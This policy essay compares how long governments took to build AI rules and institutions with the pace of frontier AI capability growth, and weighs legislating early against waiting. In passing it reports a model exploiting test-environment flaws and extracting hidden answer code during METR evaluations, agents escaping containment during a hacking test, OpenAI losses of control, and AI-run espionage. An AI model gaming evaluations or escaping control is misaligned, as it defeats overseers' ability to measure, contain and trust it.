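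Models can also cheat on capability tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

METR's newest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), use longer and more open-ended tasks. Relying on a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow roughly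 a hundredfold in 24 months.

In the same update, METR reported that models did much worse on tasks where success is hard to check. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Time horizons are therefore a better guide to hacking risks than to biological ones. A hacking agent can usually tell whether it has got into a server, much as a programmer can tell whether code runs, but someone trying to grow a virus may wait days for a result and then not know what went wrong.

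Ordinary office and research work is also messier than METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate what models can do in practice, and cites data from inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own in October. A 16-hour horizon would suggest a much higher rate. Naam is right that such a horizon doesn't mean a model can do two days of a researcher's job. But the estimate for March was 23%, so the success rate on OpenAI's own work doubled in seven months, including the last four before the EU could enforce its rules.

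Models do not become dangerous at any particular time horizon. When Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025, the best model in METR's figures had a horizon of about three and a half hours, and the hackers were using a different model. By the following summer, the best horizon was at least 16 hours, but attackers were still using ordinary Claude models.

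## How long rules and institutions take to build

A law's *build time* is the time from the decision to regulate until there is a working rule and staff able to enforce it. The EU took more than five years to build its AI Act. California took almost two years to bring SB 53 into force, counting from the introduction of SB 1047. Both had to pass a law, settle its details, find people to run it and start enforcing it, though some of this work can overlap.

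### From first draft to first enforcement

| Stage | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and passage | 38 months, from the proposal of 21 April 2021 to signature on 13 June 2024 | Almost 20 months, from the introduction of SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 to the signing of SB 53 on 29 September 2025 |
| Detailed rules | 13 months, from signature to the code of practice of 10 July 2025 | None needed before the duties began |
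| Signature to first duties | Almost 14 months, overlapping with the code | 3 months |
| First duties to enforceability | 12 months | None |
| Enforceability to first formal step | 22 days | No known step under SB 53 after 11 months |
| Proposal to enforceability | 63 months | Almost 23 months |

The EU spent 38 months drafting its law, but the original proposal did not cover frontier models, so the rules for those models took less time to draft. They became enforceable a little over three years after the European Parliament's vote of June 2023.

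At least one of those years, the wait between the first duties and the powers to enforce them, was a political choice. The European Commission used part of that year to build the structures and skills it needed for enforcement, which may be why it sent its first formal questions so soon after gaining those powers.

In California, SB 1047 passed both houses less than seven months after its introduction, but Newsom's veto delayed a frontier AI law by exactly a year, until he signed SB 53. That bill took under nine months from introduction to signature. It took effect quickly partly because it has companies write their own safety frameworks, so the state didn't first have to finish detailed rules like the audit regulations SB 1047 would have required.

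Executive Order 14110 led to a survey within 88 days, the fastest first step of all, because it relied on existing powers. Its permanent reporting rule was still unfinished when Trump revoked the order almost 15 months after it was issued.

The duties in New York's RAISE Act will begin 378 days after it was signed. Legislators are already working on a replacement. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), published eight weeks before those duties begin, describes a second bill that would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power that AI companies use.

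### How soon institutions could test a model

Britain built a testing body quickly. The government launched what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023, out of a taskforce it had set up earlier that year. The institute published results on five models in May 2024, and Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before releasing the model in June. That pre-release testing came less than eight months after the institute's launch and about fourteen months after the government set up the taskforce.

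The US AI Safety Institute began in the same month but took about a year to test a model. It signed access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and that autumn it and the British institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test came within two months of the agreements, so access was probably a bigger obstacle than expertise, though the institute was also still hiring.

Their budgets have since diverged. The British institute received £240 million in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports another £120 million in October 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts the American centre's funding at $10 million, unchanged for three fiscal years. The centre also received a $10 million loan spread over two years.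 Even with the loan, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates that the British institute has almost six times the centre's money and more than three times its staff.

The American centre has also lost capacity, which shows that an institution, once built, may not still work when a danger appears. In April 2026, according to Transformer, the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that Burns's successor had resigned after three months, and *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) found in November that the centre still had no permanent director. It continues to test models and has respected technical staff, but nobody has to act on its findings.

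The European Commission created its AI Office on 24 January 2024, almost five months before the AI Act was signed, so hiring overlapped with the end of the legislative process. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, dates the start of the office's operations to 2 August 2025. The office gained the power to demand access to a model a year later, more than 30 months after its creation. It has not published a test of a frontier model.

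Estimates of how many people in the office work on frontier models range from about 35 to 40:

- Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the evaluation unit.
- Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, relays the Commission's own figures of 145 staff in total, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance.
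- Uuk passes on a New York Times count of about 40 in the safety unit.

The Commission also wants 38 more posts. The Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes these people as already on their way, but Soares explains that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people and that the EU's fixed pay scales slow recruitment. If all 38 joined the roughly 35 people now doing this work, the office would have about half of those 150.

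American officials face the same problem with pay. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts the government needs can easily earn more at private companies. California's Office of Emergency Services has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others. But another co-author has moved to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers to OpenAI.

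New York's RAISE Act created an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator, according to *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, a statement from Governor Hochul's office. National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) reports that Hochul proposed a broader remit for the office, and the name DIGIT, in her address of 13 January 2026. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the arrival of Marc Gilman, a compliance lawyer, as deputy director on 21 September. That was nine months after Hochul signed the Act and 102 days before the Act's duties begin.

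The state has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the Act, according to the Ukrainian financial site Finance.ua. That is slightly more than the American centre's regular annual funding. The money has to cover computer systems as well as staff, and the state has not said how large the office will be.

The attorney general's enforcement unit is newer still, announced 45 days before the duties begin. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) explains that the unit will lead enforcement of the Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations. Its staff size is not public.

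The third body is a research centre at Binghamton University whose job is to test models. *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, another statement from Hochul's office, announced $55 million for it in January 2026, including $30 million from private donors. Hochul launched the centre on 10 November. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, using the state's shared computing power, but can study only what companies disclose publicly. The centre will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers (2026), a financial news site.

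| Institution | Start | Known resources | First known test of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | About £66 million a year | Within 6 to 8 months |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISSI | November 2023 | $10 million a year, plus a loan | After about 12 months |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | 145 staff, 38 of them in AI safety | None published after 34 months |
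| New York's DIGIT office | December 2025 | $10.4 million; first full-time hire in September 2026 | None; it reviews documents and reports |
| New York attorney general's unit | November 2026 | Not public | None; it enforces the law |
| Binghamton centre | Announced January 2026, launched November 2026 | $55 million; more than 80 scientists | None yet |

Few of these bodies have both testing skill and legal power. Britain has experienced testers, but they depend on companies' cooperation. The EU can legally demand a model but has far fewer people than it probably needs to examine one.

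### How other fields compare

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, took longer than the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in January 2012, lawmakers adopted it in April 2016, and it applied from 25 May 2018, 76 months after the proposal. About 25 of those months gave businesses and authorities time to prepare, almost the same as the AI Act's gap between signature and enforcement. France's data protection authority imposed the first large fine, €50 million on Google, within eight months of the law starting to apply. The authority had been supervising privacy since the 1970s, so it didn't have to build a staff from nothing.

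American workplace-safety rules are a more discouraging comparison. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) finished between 1981 and 2010. Its *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports an average of 93 months from the first public sign of work to the final rule, including 39 months after OSHA had published a proposal. The fastest standard took 15 months and the slowest about 19 years.

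The average leaves out standards that the agency had not finished. It had been working on a rule for silica dust since 1997 and still had none in 2012, so counting such cases would raise the average.

OSHA is unusually slow, however. According to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012), its process took about 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's. That implies roughly 62 months for the EPA and no more than 47 for the Transportation Department.

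Scholars disagree about whether federal rulemaking is slow. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), Yackee and Yackee used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that agencies issued many rules fairly quickly. Procedural requirements seemed to speed up the process, though this effect weakened or reversed for proposals that had been pending a long time. The same researchers studied earlier decades in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012). Scholars use "ossification" to mean that procedure has made rulemaking too rigid and slow. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply to the 2012 article, points to the many specialists who consider delay a serious problem at the agencies they know.

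Both sides may be right about different rules. A count of every rule includes many routine ones, while GAO looked only at standards that OSHA considered significant. Specialists' complaints are weak evidence about the average speed of rulemaking but stronger evidence about contested, technical rules, as limits on frontier models would be. State agencies may be faster. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders in all 50 states and found that their agencies issue numerous rules.

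Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Statutes or court orders set time frames for nine of OSHA's 58 standards. Those nine took 55 months on average, which implies an average of about 100 months for the other 49. The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, because at least three of the nine were also exempt from some procedures, and legislators may have set deadlines for problems that were already well understood.

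### What a crisis speeds up

After a disaster, legislators can pass a law in months. The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001 after an accounting fraud. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act 240 days later, tightening the rules for company accounts. But the audit regulator it created was not ready to operate until April 2003. Large companies did not need audits of their internal financial controls until financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004, more than 27 months after Bush signed the act.

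The EU was faster with its COVID certificate, which let people prove their vaccination or test status when they travelled. The Commission proposed the law on 17 March 2021, and it applied 106 days later, from 1 July, with a working technical system. Lawmakers already knew what the certificate had to record, and national health services held most of the data. Sarbanes–Oxley needed new audit standards and a new regulator, which took much longer to create.

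The reaction to the Hugging Face attack has followed a similar pattern so far. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, announced their kill switch bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. Trump and the companies signed their voluntary accord 80 days after the attack began. Britain's 28 October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). By 1 December, 143 days after the attack began, neither Congress nor California's legislature had passed a new rule for frontier developers in response.

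That could still change quickly. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that legislation sometimes comes in short bursts between long lulls, often after a frightening event. On that view, 143 days of little activity are almost no help in predicting the next 143 days.

An executive branch can also act without a new law if it already has the power. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. No procedure required officials to use the government's existing capacity to test models. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest for influence around the president, in which the government's own evaluations seem to have counted for little.

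A crisis also draws effort away from other dangers. OSHA officials told GAO that when one standard became the priority, work on several other standards suffered. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology has warned the EU AI Office against spending all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. Doing so would leave fewer people working on biology, where nobody can yet put a date on the danger.

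### What can be ready before the danger is known

Long build times, often given as a reason to write rules early, justify doing so only for work that cannot be sped up in a crisis and does not depend on knowing exactly what the danger will be.

The Binghamton centre's founders announced it in January 2026 with a general mission in AI safety, security and transparency. By the time it opened, agents had escaped from test environments, and its co-chair, Greg Morrisett, named preventing such escapes as one of the problems it would work on (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*). The centre could take up this danger even though its founders had not singled it out.

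Standing staff can also make later rules faster. Officials at the Mine Safety and Health Administration told GAO that it helps them set standards to have inspectors who visit every mine at least twice a year and a dedicated research group. OSHA, by contrast, has to arrange time-consuming site visits to learn about hazards. A team that tests each new frontier model would give an AI regulator knowledge similar to what mine inspectors provide.

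Legal access to models can also come early, since the right to examine a model need not specify what the examiner will look for. Reporting channels can also open early. The EU opened confidential tools for whistleblowers and complaints when its enforcement powers began, and New York opened its registration portal before its duties applied. But a channel's usefulness is limited by the definition of what must be reported through it, as California's response to the Hugging Face attack showed.

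Specific tests and limits are harder to prepare. The best models went from failing all of the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking challenges to passing most of them in about a year. A legal limit based on those challenges would have become outdated just as quickly, whether or not the models could do serious damage. In biology, researchers still disagree about which test scores indicate that a model would really help a novice, so a legislator choosing a number in advance would mostly be guessing.

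OSHA can issue temporary standards for urgent hazards without its usual procedure, but as of 2012 it had not issued one since 1983, because it found the required evidence too hard to assemble. Lawmakers can pass a law years in advance that lets an AI regulator suspend a dangerous model, but the regulator may never be able to use that power if it must first prove that a catastrophe is imminent.

### Counting back from December 2028

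Suppose forecasters expect a dangerous capability on 1 December 2028, 24 months after 1 December 2026, and a government wants an enforceable rule by then. The latest it can start depends on which precedent it follows.

| Precedent | Build time | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 alone, introduction to application | 12 months | December 2027 |
| California, including the vetoed SB 1047 | 23 months | January 2027 |
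| EU rules for frontier models, from the Parliament's vote of June 2023 | Almost 38 months | October 2025 |
| OSHA standard with a deadline, to final rule | 55 months | May 2024 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to enforceability | 63 months | August 2023 |
| GDPR, proposal to application | 76 months | August 2022 |
| Average OSHA standard, to final rule | 93 months | March 2021 |

Only the two Californian precedents leave enough time, and the first leaves less than it appears to. An ordinary California bill introduced at the start of 2028 would take effect on 1 January 2029, a month too late, so legislators would have to use the session that begins in January 2027 to pass a law that applies from January 2028. If the governor vetoed it, a second attempt on the normal calendar would miss the date, although an urgency measure could still meet it.

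Writing detailed rules would take most of the remaining time. If the governor signed the bill at the end of September 2027 and experts took 13 months to write a code, as they did in Europe, they would finish at the end of October 2028. Companies would have about a month to adapt before the capability was expected.

The testing team should start before the law passes. A team founded in December 2026 would be testing unreleased models by August 2027 at the British pace, or by December 2027 at the American pace. If the state waited until the law was signed and then hired as slowly as New York did, its first full-time employee would arrive in late June 2028, with five months left.

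The tests should be written last. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow 64-fold over the two years but less than threefold in the final six months. A test written in June 2028 would therefore be much closer to the capabilities of the models it was used on than one legislators put into the bill in early 2027.

The forecast could also be wrong. If the capability arrived in December 2027, a year early, the law would still be a month from taking effect, and the government would have to rely on its new testing team and whatever access companies granted voluntarily. If it arrived in 2030, a numerical limit fixed in 2027 would be three years old, and the government would have paid for the team for longer than planned, though the team could spend the time testing each new generation of models.

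## The arguments for legislating before or after a capability appears

A government risks targeting the wrong danger if it legislates early and acting too late if it waits. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, society can still change how it develops, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, businesses and customers depend on the technology and resist changes to it.

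The related *pacing problem* is that technology changes faster than law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites a 2011 book on it by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. The pacing problem is about how slowly legislatures act, while Collingridge's dilemma is about not knowing early on what a law should require, so solving one would not solve the other.

Collingridge thought people could manage the dilemma by making decisions they could later correct and keeping alternatives available. He argued that many small installations leave more options open than a few very large ones with specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI depends on very large data centres, so by his standard it will be hard to redirect once companies have paid for them.

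Past technologies have proved easier to control than the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that millions of dirty cars were on the road before regulators began to clean them up, but regulators did eventually bring emissions under control. They could do this because the pollutants were familiar, even when the engines were new. In civil aviation and nuclear power, nobody could calculate the chance of a rare disaster precisely, but a small number of competent organisations ran the equipment, so engineers could build in several layers of protection.

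Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few developers, but anyone can copy a model once its parameters are public. The article finds risks hardest to manage when they come from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which describes general-purpose AI fairly well. It adds that letting the law catch up later works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible.

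### The case for acting early

The argument for early legislation has four premises:

1. AI capabilities grow faster than legislatures can respond.
2. Rules and regulators take years to build.
3. Some of the possible harms are irreversible.
4. Lawmakers can revise an early rule that turns out to be wrong.

If all four hold, lawmakers should start before a dangerous capability appears. In July 2023, Anderljung and 23 coauthors from AI companies, universities and research institutes argued for this approach. They did not think existing models posed severe risks to public safety, but they wanted governments to develop safety standards, require disclosure and prepare ways to enforce both, because AI was advancing quickly and an effective regime would take a long time to establish.

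There is strong evidence that AI capabilities have grown rapidly. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, from October 2024, reported that models had gone from solving 1.96% of a set of real programming problems to 49% in a year. On the hardest part of a graduate-level science test, scores had risen from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, close to human experts' score of 81.2%.

In September 2026 Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws, asked AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. According to KTVU, they expected AI progress to "exceed the current speed of government action", but they did not see the pact as a replacement for law.

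However, rapidly rising test scores do not show when a model will become dangerous. Models' science scores had nearly reached the experts' level by September 2024, yet AI gave novices no significant help in the laboratory trial of summer 2025. Rapid progress also means that detailed rules go out of date sooner. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), accepts that AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track" and concludes that governments should start by requiring transparency.

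The claim about build times is true of most precedents, but the Commerce Department sent its first survey in under three months because it already had the power to. A government with such powers could wait for better evidence before acting. Waiting works less well for testing models, which requires experienced staff, so the claim mainly supports hiring testers early.

The release of an AI model is harder to reverse than the sale of a car, because no authority can recall parameters that people all over the world have downloaded. Anderljung and colleagues describe how Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted its parameters on several websites. In other cases, rivals needed between seven months and two years to match a new model. If a dangerous model spreads within two years, a country that needs three years to write its rules will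 finish after the model is available.

An early law may not prevent a model's release, since the developer could be in a country without such a law. Regulation can also have effects that are hard to reverse. Anderljung and colleagues worry that a licensing system would concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, and that governments could abuse their authority over models. But legislators could at least repeal a bad licensing system, whereas they could not withdraw a released model.

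Lawmakers have revised frontier AI rules, but mostly to loosen them. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in a day, and New York postponed its act by 288 days. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, although the same amendments added a ban on certain sexual images. California still had not changed its definition of a critical safety incident 143 days after the Hugging Face attack began. These few cases may not be typical, because the White House opposed binding safety rules during this period. But they give supporters of a weak law reason to doubt that legislators will strengthen it later.

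### Anthropic's deadline of April 2026

In its 2024 article, Anthropic urged governments to act within eighteen months because the "window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". It preferred a federal law, with state laws as a fallback. The table compares its requests with the situation at the end of the eighteen months.

| Anthropic's request in October 2024 | Position at the end of April 2026 |
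|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety policies and risk evaluations | In force in California; EU developers report to the AI Office, which could not yet enforce this |
| Some way to verify what companies publish | California penalises false statements but requires no outside audit |
| Incentives to make the policies effective | California penalises large developers that break their own policies, however weak the policies are |
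| Simple rules aimed at catastrophic risks | Largely met by SB 53 |
| Preferably a federal law | None |

California had therefore met the most modest of these requests four months before the deadline. New York had signed its act but postponed it, and Illinois had not yet signed the bill that would require audits.

The eighteen-month deadline was well timed for cyberattacks. About a year before the article, Anthropic had warned of real risks in cybersecurity and weapons within two to three years, or between roughly October 2025 and October 2026. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, slightly before that period. Claude Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in April 2026, the month the deadline expired. The forecast remains untested in biology because nobody has shown when models began to give novices real help.

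Anthropic built some of the models that bore out its forecast, which gave it an unusual advantage in making it. It also has a commercial interest in how governments regulate its industry. Lawfare advises policymakers to consider the views of Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, but with "healthy skepticism" because of his financial stake. A British public body ran the April test, so the support for the cyber forecast doesn't come only from Anthropic.

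Anthropic also predicted that delay might lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation". Congress had passed no hurried law by December 2026. The closest match to this prediction is the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic's models, apparently with little regard for the government's own tests.

### The case for waiting

The argument for waiting also has four premises:

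1. Nobody knows in advance what form the danger will take or how to test for it.
2. Rules are hard to change once they are in force.
3. The costs fall on harmless models and small developers.
4. Existing law can deal with incidents in the meantime.

One position is that lawmakers should regulate a capability only after someone has demonstrated it. People can hold this position and still take the risks seriously. In the 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become capable of mass harm, but did not know exactly how the risks would appear or how best to test for them. He saw a "high risk that legislation written ahead of time would end up being ineffective".

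Amodei bases this partly on Anthropic's experience with its own rulebook. He writes that a company following a fixed list of safety requirements could easily devote 95% of its compliance effort to items that turn out to matter very little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. The 95% figure is illustrative, but he says Anthropic has seen this pattern several times. A company can rewrite its rulebook much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

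The record since 2023 supports him on the details of the danger, but not on its general kind. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues listed four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Within about three years, AI had carried out most of an espionage campaign and agents had escaped from their developer's tests, though neither caused a catastrophe. Legislators did not foresee that the best-known escape would happen during a company's own test and injure nobody. Largely for those reasons, California officials concluded that SB 53 did not cover it.

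But waiting did not give California a better reporting rule. SB 1047 would probably have required a report on the attack, while SB 53, which legislators wrote a year later with more evidence available, probably did not. Legislators had narrowed the reporting duty in response to opponents, which fits Collingridge's account that organised resistance grows along with knowledge. Uncertainty about the form a danger will take is a good reason to avoid detailed technical limits, but also a reason to define reportable incidents broadly.

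Waiting for more evidence can also introduce bias. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on natural resources such as fisheries. When nobody knows how much fishing is sustainable, political pressure favours optimistic estimates and therefore overfishing. AI companies that profit from rapid releases have a similar reason to prefer reassuring interpretations of ambiguous test results. Officials can be biased in the other direction. Anderljung and colleagues warn of "regulatory creep", in which a regulator keeps expanding its list of dangerous capabilities.

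Supporters of early laws also recognise that rules can become difficult to change. Anderljung and colleagues warned that "premature government action could risk ossification", and the history of a threshold they suggested supports that warning. In July 2023 they proposed 10^26 operations as a possible threshold, and Biden's executive order adopted it three months later as a provisional figure. The order is no longer in force, but state laws still use the number.

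A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated because better algorithms produce more capability from the same compute. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a threshold that would fall automatically by formula. If algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023 would fall to 1.25 × 10^25 by 2026, close to the EU's threshold. California's annual review, by contrast, can only recommend a change.

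Anderljung and colleagues accept that any definition will cover some harmless models. They propose a clear exemption for models trained with less than about 10^26 operations, an amount that would have cost nearly $100 million or more at the time. The revenue thresholds in the state laws also protect smaller companies. These exemptions largely answer the complaint about small developers. However, they strengthen the objection Newsom raised in his veto, that laws based on size miss small but dangerous models.

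Regulation could also slow research on making AI reliable and safe, which would worsen the problem it is meant to solve, though Anderljung and colleagues, who raise this possibility, don't estimate the size of the effect. Anthropic, by contrast, reports that its safety research has had unexpected benefits for AI science in general, but it has an incentive to describe its own safety work as productive.

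California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the best evidence that existing law can respond to incidents. The state filed it 128 days after the attack began, without relying on a frontier AI statute. Courts can order compensation and future changes, which may be enough when the loss is a few customer datasets. But Anderljung and colleagues want special rules only for models that could cause harm so serious that remedies after the event ("ex post remedies") would be insufficient. Existing law is therefore a reasonable answer to incidents like those of 2026, but a poor one to the catastrophes that frontier laws target, because a court cannot undo harm such as an epidemic.

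### Who changed their position in 2026

Amodei now wants binding rules. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic supported transparency laws. In his 2026 essay he writes that "the risks are clearly here", citing the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview. He proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

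Amodei presents this as the same method applied to new evidence. He still opposes the stricter controls that might suit a threat to all of humanity, writing that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". His method is consistent, but it conflicts with his own account of how slowly governments work. A bill introduced in the summer of 2026 would take effect in the summer of 2027 at the pace of SB 53, or a year later if it took as long as California's whole effort. If the dangers already justify binding rules, lawmakers needed to start writing them before the evidence was clear. Amodei nearly concedes this when he describes current policy efforts as "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

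OpenAI has moved in the same direction, from opposing SB 1047 to asking California to strengthen SB 53. Newsom now wants powers similar to some he vetoed. All three changes followed capability demonstrations or incidents. That is what people who favor waiting would want, but it also supports the warning that governments tend to act only after something has gone wrong.

### Laws that produce evidence

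Legislators can reduce the dilemma by passing a light law early, mainly to inform a stronger law later. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others describes an "evidence dilemma" very similar to Collingridge's, in which acting too soon can entrench ineffective policies, while delay can leave society exposed. It recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify", which the experts Newsom convened after his veto first outlined in their 2025 report. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules.

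A reporting requirement takes much less advance knowledge to write than a law that sets technical limits. Legislators don't need to know which test will matter to require companies to report what they test. An unnecessary report also does far less harm than an unnecessary ban.

But legislators still have to decide what counts as evidence. When they narrowly defined a critical safety incident in SB 53, they had to guess which events would be informative before any had occurred, which recreated the problem the law was meant to solve. The Carnegie report says California must ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents.

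Gathering evidence also does not speed up the law that is supposed to follow it. While officials collect reports, companies train new models, build data centres and gain customers, so control may become harder as officials learn more. A law that produces evidence therefore works best alongside powers that officials can use quickly. SB 53 grants few such powers, and the Carnegie report describes it as a critical first step that should not be the last.

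### Laws that switch on when a capability appears

Lawmakers could also impose strict duties in advance but apply them only to models that reach a stated level of danger. Anthropic proposed this in 2024, using its Responsible Scaling Policy as a prototype. Under that policy, if tests show that a model has a certain capability, the company must apply certain protections. Developers of models below that level would have to run the tests but would avoid the strict duties, which addresses much of the complaint about cost.

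Suppose a law required stronger safeguards for any model that completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack in at least three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview would have triggered the law in April 2026 with exactly three successes. But ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 20% would trigger the law about 32% of the time, while one with a true rate of 40% would fall short about 17% of the time. More attempts would reduce these errors but cost more. The law would also have to fix how much computing the model could use on each attempt, because the institute found that performance was still rising at the computing limit it used.

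Choosing a threshold for biology would be harder. If a law took effect once a model reached the human score on a test, OpenAI's virology troubleshooting questions and its protocol questions would give starting dates at least fourteen months apart. Experts do not agree on which test better predicts real help with a weapon, so legislators would still have to predict the danger when they chose one.

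A law triggered by capability also can't apply to a model until it has been tested. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to know before training whether a rule would cover a planned model, partly because thieves can steal a model before its release, but a test score is available only after at least some training. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents escaped during the kind of hacking test that such a law would rely on. A duty to contain models during testing would therefore need an earlier trigger, such as compute. Under Amodei's proposal, compute would determine which models need testing, and the results would determine whether the government can block them.

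Anderljung and colleagues discuss another option, which doesn't require regulators to decide what test score counts as dangerous. A regulator would identify the most capable model that tests had shown to be safe, and the rules would apply to any model likely to be more capable. The threshold would rise as evaluators cleared more models. This puts the burden on showing safety, but someone would still have to predict whether a new model will be more capable than the old one. That is difficult when the new model uses less compute but better data or algorithms.

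An agency could update the tests without a new statute, and would probably have to because models outgrow them quickly. This makes the choice of measurement easier to correct, as Collingridge recommended, but gives officials more discretion. Amodei wants the power to block models limited to his four dangers, with protections against political favouritism. A capability trigger can therefore spare harmless models and postpone the choice of a number, but it works only if people trust the body that eventually makes that choice.

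### Where the sides disagree

Some of the disagreement is about facts that better evidence could settle:

- Whether current models help a novice produce a biological weapon. A new laboratory trial could measure part of this.
- Whether broader incident reports would have warned the state before July 2026. The records of OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control could help answer this.
- Whether legislatures tighten AI laws as readily as they loosen them. California's response to the Hugging Face attack will be an early test.
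- How much compliance slows useful research. Companies' records under SB 53 and the EU rules could replace the current guesses.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose a law costs companies $50 million a year and prevents one in ten of the catastrophes it targets. The law pays for itself only if the yearly chance of a catastrophe is at least 50% when the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, or at least 0.5% when it would cost $100 billion. People who agree on the probabilities may still disagree on how to compare deaths with money, or whether to accept a guaranteed cost to avoid a very unlikely disaster.

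The two sides may also disagree about who should have the burden of proof. Supporters of early laws generally want developers to show that a powerful model is safe, while supporters of waiting want the government to show that it is dangerous. Whoever has the burden loses when tests are inconclusive, as they have been in biology.

People also disagree about who should hold power over the technology. Amodei worries about leaving advanced AI entirely to either companies or governments, and Anderljung and colleagues fear both industry influence over regulators and political abuse of regulatory powers. Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, thinks regulation belongs at the federal level. The Hugging Face attack gave him no reason to change that view, because it revealed a danger but not which government should deal with it.
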